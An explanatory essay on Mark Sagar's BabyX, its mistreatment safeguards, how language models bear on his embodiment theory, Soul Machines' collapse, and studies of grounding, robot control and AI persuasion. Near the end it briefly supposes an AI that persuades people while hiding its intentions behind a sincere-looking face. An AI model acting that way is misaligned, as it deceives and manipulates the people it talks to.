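Even if BabyX feels nothing, cruelty to it might change the person who is cruel. Seth similarly worries that treating machines that merely seem conscious as if they had no feelings could brutalise people's minds. Sagar and his colleagues looked for evidence in research on violent video games and found large reviews that contradict one another. Some individual studies suggest that more realistic and immersive games lead to more aggression. BabyX is very realistic, and its user sits where a parent would, so the developers chose to be careful. They also worried that people who had lost a baby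 or could not have one might become attached to something that could not return the attachment.

A real baby gets frustrated when she fails at a task, and a parent sometimes speaks sharply to stop her doing something. The developers considered such episodes a normal part of life for BabyX too and did not want to forbid them. They reserved the word "mistreatment" for things like deliberate meanness. Repeated sharp words would probably also count as mistreatment.

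That makes mistreatment hard to prevent through the interface alone. The developers limited stroking to the upper arm and did not show the user's hand on screen. They considered software that would detect mistreatment and end the session, but judged it more practical to keep the public out. As of 2021, only the developers and participants in ethically approved, closely supervised child development experiments could use BabyX. The developers saw possible good uses outside the laboratory, such as training medical students to treat a baby in pain, but thought the risks mostly outweighed the benefits for the time being. They also proposed a company ethics committee that would review experiments and commercial uses in advance, periodically reassess BabyX's moral status, and write new rules if that status changed.

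## Did large language models change Sagar's position, or prove it wrong?

Sagar had been working on BabyX for years when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained mainly to predict text. Such a model has no infancy or simulated hormones, and its developers do not begin by giving it a body. Sagar included language models in his account of the mind and kept the rest of it. The models' performance since then refutes the view that a machine needs a body before it can reason well, but Sagar never clearly held that view.

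### What Sagar has said since ChatGPT

Sagar's fullest comments on language models come from a Techopedia interview, which Soul Machines dates to 10 November 2023 in its press list. The interviewer asked whether language models might be only a bridging technology. Sagar said no, they were "very significant" and "a component of cognition". He said that relationships between words structure a lot of human thought, so a model of those relationships can do "incredibly powerful things".

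He then said that language models weren't doing visual perception or emotional processing. As Sagar described it, a language model has the words "heavy", "hot" and "cold" and their associations, but not a baby's experience of handling things. It holds human knowledge, but only as relations between symbols. He expected that people would eventually interact with a single character, something like C-3PO in *Star Wars*, with many components communicating behind the scenes.

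This view is more favorable than his complaint around 2016 about programs that churn through big data. But BabyX's software could already include neural networks as components, and a language model could be added in the same way. ChatGPT gave Sagar a far better language module than he could have built, but he didn't see it as a reason to drop the other modules.

Sagar kept to this position in July 2024, in a keynote called "Beyond the Illusion of Life". The abstract published by SIGGRAPH lists language among the systems to simulate, alongside sensing, emotion, behaviour and movement. It again links a character's inner life to its body. The organisers had made the body one of the conference's themes and placed Sagar's talk under it, so some of the emphasis on the body may be theirs.

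Silverton Consulting's account of the talk, a listener's paraphrase, says that the developers keep BabyX's long-term memory temporary and limited, and that Sagar mentioned ethical problems with making it permanent. The abstract doesn't include this. If this is right, BabyX can't grow up. Sagar's team was not running the most direct test of his boldest idea, which would be to raise a simulated infant for years and see whether it became generally intelligent.

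In March 2025 Sagar discussed the future of AI on a podcast with Rachel Hunter (2025), *Creating Emotionally Intelligent AI with Mark Sagar*. That May, Bednarski and colleagues presented caregiver research that Sagar co-authored, so his work on BabyX continued after he left the company. He does not appear to have commented publicly in 2026 on what language models can now do, which isn't evidence either way about whether he has changed his mind.

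### How Soul Machines adopted language models

As of 2021, Soul Machines built its commercial avatar, the Digital Person, mainly with ordinary AI engineering and added some parts of BabyX's brain model, chiefly for eye and body movement, perception and emotion. Sagar told Lee that the commercial avatars didn't have "all the complicated intelligence" of the research models, though he expected to merge the two over time. In 2024, Silverton Consulting's writer still could not tell how much of BabyX had reached the products.

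All Things Distributed's *Bringing Digital People to life with autonomous animation* explains how a Digital Person worked in February 2023. Software turned the user's speech into text, identified the request, and passed it to a routine that produced a reply. Amazon's Alexa works in much the same way. Soul Machines added two-way video, so the avatar could react to the user's face and the user could see it react. To make the faces, the company scanned real people. Each scan produced two to three terabytes of data. Staff then labelled every muscle contraction and trained a machine learning model on the results.

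By April 2023 Soul Machines had added ChatGPT to the studio where its clients designed their avatars, according to Tech Brew's *Virtual humans aim to put a face on AI. Literally* (2023). Greg Cross, Sagar's co-founder and then its chief executive, hoped that excitement about language models would revive interest in virtual people. In July the company announced a digital copy of the K-pop singer Mark Tuan that could chat with fans about virtually any topic. The copy combined OpenAI's GPT with the company's own "Digital Brain", according to Soul Machines' *"Digital Mark" is the first celebrity to attach their likeness to GPT* (2023). A year later several of the company's assistants ran on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o.

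Sagar had described the language model as one component of a larger mind. In these products, the language model seems to have handled most of the reasoning, while the technology related to BabyX mainly animated the face.

In 2021 Sagar warned that competitors' costs would explode. He was talking about stored loops of animation, so language models don't show he was wrong about that. But competitors' costs for conversation fell, because any of them could rent a language model that made much of the script author's work unnecessary.

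### Does the company's failure count against the theory?

According to Keall's mid-2024 New Zealand Herald article, *Founders out Greg Cross and Mark Sagar out*, Soul Machines raised more than US$135 million from investors. By then it had gone through several rounds of layoffs and lost some of its best-known clients. The bank ANZ stopped offering its avatar, Jamie, to customers in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Air New Zealand had tried an avatar called Sophie but settled on Oscar, a cartoon chatbot it developed itself.

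Cross and Sagar resigned from the board in June 2024, and Sagar stepped down as chief scientific officer at about the same time. Neither gave a reason. The company turned to selling assistants to the public, with a free version and a basic plan at US$12.99 a month. Tim Warren, who founded another chatbot firm, told Keall that Soul Machines' avatars might be more realistic and responsive, but many customers wanted "something cheap and commoditised".

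Two KPMG accountants became receivers of Soul Machines on 5 February 2026 (Tim Hunter, *Soul Machines in receivership*, 2026) and looked for buyers. In their first report, they put the company's debts at more than NZ$19.5 million, according to NBR's *Soul Machines owes $19.5m in receivership* (2026).

None of this tests Sagar's theory of intelligence. The product used only parts of the brain model, and another company's language model eventually supplied much of the conversation. The collapse of Soul Machines is therefore no more evidence against the idea that intelligence needs simulated dopamine than commercial success would have been evidence for it.

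The failure does count against the idea, encouraged by Sagar's argument about communication, that companies would pay a lot more for a machine with an expressive face. Even this evidence is indirect, since a bank might drop an avatar because customers disliked it or because it worked well but cost too much.

### Reasoning without a childhood

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

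Nobody raised Claude from infancy or gave it virtual hormones, so advanced reasoning doesn't require either. The claim in essays from 2023 and 2024 that general intelligence requires a body now needs at least a large exception for mathematics. The proof has no bearing on Sagar's own claim that copying the human systems would be enough, but it does remove a reason to copy them, since an engineer who mainly wants a machine that can do mathematics doesn't need to start with a simulated baby.

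A defender of embodiment can reply that Claude got the benefit of a body second-hand, because people with bodies wrote the text it learned from. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that language models give good answers where their training text contains enough consistent and accurate language from people who had the relevant experience. In the paper's words, the model "exploits this grounding without possessing it".

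Grounding here means whatever connects a symbol to what it stands for. The point about borrowing is probably right historically, since Claude would have had nothing to read without human childhoods. But it shows only that someone needed a body. If a machine can get the results of embodied learning by reading, it doesn't have to repeat the learning. A proof that nobody had written before also suggests models can go well beyond what they borrowed.

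Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, try to separate the two requirements. They define intelligence as having four abilities and ask what each one needs:

- Motivation needs a way to rank some states of the world above others, and the ranking has to come from something outside the symbols.
- Prediction needs only enough data, as language models have shown with text.
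- Understanding causes needs interaction, because an agent has to act and see what changes.
- Learning from experience needs both a way to rank states and a way to move towards better ones.

They argue that an agent could get all of this in a digital environment with consistent rules. Their example is a language model that can use the internet, write its own tools and ask one cooperative person for help. Its task is to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It could sell small programs, see which bring in the most, and do more of what works.

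Much depends on how emotion and intelligence are defined. Ma and Narayanan treat emotion as a human property that intelligence doesn't require, so an "uncaring computer algorithm" can qualify as intelligent. Sagar thinks emotion is part of how a mind decides what to do, and he would not accept that it can be left out so easily. Ma and Narayanan also dispute Damasio's view, which ties reason to the regulation of a living body. They argue that staying alive is just a very hard, long-lasting goal, and that a hard enough digital goal could take its place. That is plausible, though it leaves open whether an agent with many competing goals would need something like emotion to choose among them.

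Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in physical space. BabyX exists only in a computer, so strictly it is one of their digital agents, although they also mention "virtual embodiment". But BabyX's simulated body lets it learn from the effects of its own movements, which is close to what they mean by interaction. They could therefore agree with Sagar that a learner should act and get feedback, and disagree only about whether it needs hands and a face to do so.

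BabyX also falls short of what some defenders of embodiment require. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists physical limits and the need to maintain a metabolism among the constraints a body imposes, and BabyX has no metabolism. The paper acknowledges that the case for embodiment is more contested than the case for causal reasoning. It adopts a moderate version, in which a body supplies mental structures that training on language alone can't provide. Researchers can test that version, and the results are mixed.

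### Heavy, hot and cold

The simplest test is to ask people and language models to rate the same words, such as how strongly they experience "lemon" by taste or how pleasant "holiday" is. If a model has missed something by never tasting a lemon, its taste ratings should match people's less closely than its pleasantness ratings do.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an early version of a study Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, found roughly this pattern. Models could learn the emotional side of words from language alone, but their knowledge of the sensory and motor side was "impoverished". After comparing text-only models with models that had also learned from images, the researchers suggested that partial access to the senses might be enough for humanlike concepts, and that adding more might not bring steady gains.

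Sagar's contrast between an infant and a language model was half right. He was right that models, at least those of that generation, lacked a grasp of heavy, hot and cold. But he also said they lacked emotion, and they had learned a lot about emotion words by reading.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) used a more revealing method in *The Grounding Gap*. They asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for whatever properties or situations came to mind for each of a list of abstract words. A person who hears "art" might think of a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and word association.

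For each word, they calculated the share of answers in each category. They then measured how closely the model matched people with a correlation, averaged over the four categories. For emotional answers, for example, the correlation is 1 if the words that draw many from people are exactly those that draw many from the model, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. In a second experiment they used other words and categories, and in a third they asked for ratings again, this time on 14 dimensions such as colour, taste, emotion and morality.

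| Task | Words | Best model compared with people | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| List what comes to mind | 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| List what comes to mind | 236 abstract words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rate on set dimensions | 751 nouns | 0.76 | 0.89 |

A correlation of 0.37 is low. In a single category, it would mean the model's answers account for about 14% of the variation in people's. The models relied heavily on word association and mentioned emotions and inner states much less than people did. They were also more like one another than like people, and larger models did no better. Another AI had sorted the answers, but the results hardly changed when the researchers re-sorted some by hand.

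On the ratings, the gap mostly closed, and larger models did do better. So the models can identify that a word relates to emotion or touch when asked, but they don't mention it the way people do. Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside Google's Gemma models and found features that track categories such as "social" and "sensorimotor". When they strengthened one of these features, the model listed more properties of that kind.

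This is the best recent evidence for Sagar's side, and it fits his picture of a system that works mainly with relations between words. It also complicates the earlier result, in which models seemed to do better on emotion than on the senses when rating words. When they answer freely about abstract words, they leave out emotion but mention the senses about as often as people do, though often for different words.

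The gap may have causes other than the lack of a body. Companies train their chatbots to be informative, and a chatbot may respond to "list what comes to mind" with something like a dictionary entry. To support Sagar's explanation, researchers would need to show that a system gives more humanlike answers when it has learned through a real or simulated body. BabyX's vocabulary is too small for it to be tested this way.

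It is also unclear how much the gap matters for intelligence. When people agree closely about what "justice" brings to mind, it shows that they have had similar lives. A system could think of different things first and still reason well about justice. The gap is more worrying for a machine that has to understand people, which is what Sagar most wants to build.

None of these experiments deals with what Sagar means by emotional processing. He means a state that changes how the rest of the system runs, as BabyX's virtual stress does, rather than knowledge that "funeral" is a sad word. Researchers have begun to look for something closer to this. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues that found directions in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. If such activity shifted a model's priorities across many tasks, the model would have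 acquired part of what Sagar wants from emotion without anyone designing it in.

### A language model in a robot's body

In Sagar's developmental argument, moving and sensing come before words. Engineers have now tried the reverse order. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which reports a test of general-purpose language models controlling a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

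Astra controlled the robot without having grown up in its body, so an AI can develop its other abilities first and get a body last. Sagar's remark that language models lack visual perception is also out of date, and was already becoming less true when he made it. But Astra failed in 39 of 100 simulated attempts, which is a lot for a system that does so well at knowledge work. One would expect the effects of never having grown up in a body to show in physical skill, and Ma and Narayanan allow that physical intuition may require a body.

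How much a result like this proves also depends on how much the model has to do itself. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) varied this in *Claude plays robotics*. They connected language models to bodies ranging from toy control systems to a real four-legged robot, and let them give commands at different levels, down to directing the motors. A model needs very little knowledge of balance to send "walk forward" to a ready-made controller, but to set each motor itself, it needs something much closer to what a baby learns by waving her arms about.

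Neither kind of test compares a language model with a system that learned through a body from the beginning. Such a system might be more reliable or need far less data. Sagar's argument gives some reason to expect this, but BabyX has not had a comparable test.

### Do people need a face?

Sagar's most modest argument was that people work best with a machine whose attention and feelings they can read. But an AI evidently doesn't need a simulated nervous system to affect people strongly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

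That falls short of refuting Sagar, because persuading someone is different from cooperating with them, and a machine can persuade well while hiding its intentions. If anything, people have more reason to want to know what is going on inside a machine that can persuade them. If it had a hidden aim, a sincere-looking expression would make matters worse.

Soul Machines' own evidence for faces is weak. *Meet the best ChatGPT api*, a marketing page, describes the company's avatars as "reportedly" 92% more effective and 85% more engaging than typical chatbots, but those chatbots may differ from the avatars in many ways besides lacking a face. A fair trial would give two groups of people the same language model, with an expressive face for only one group, and measure how well each group did a shared task and how often its members misjudged what the machine was about to do.
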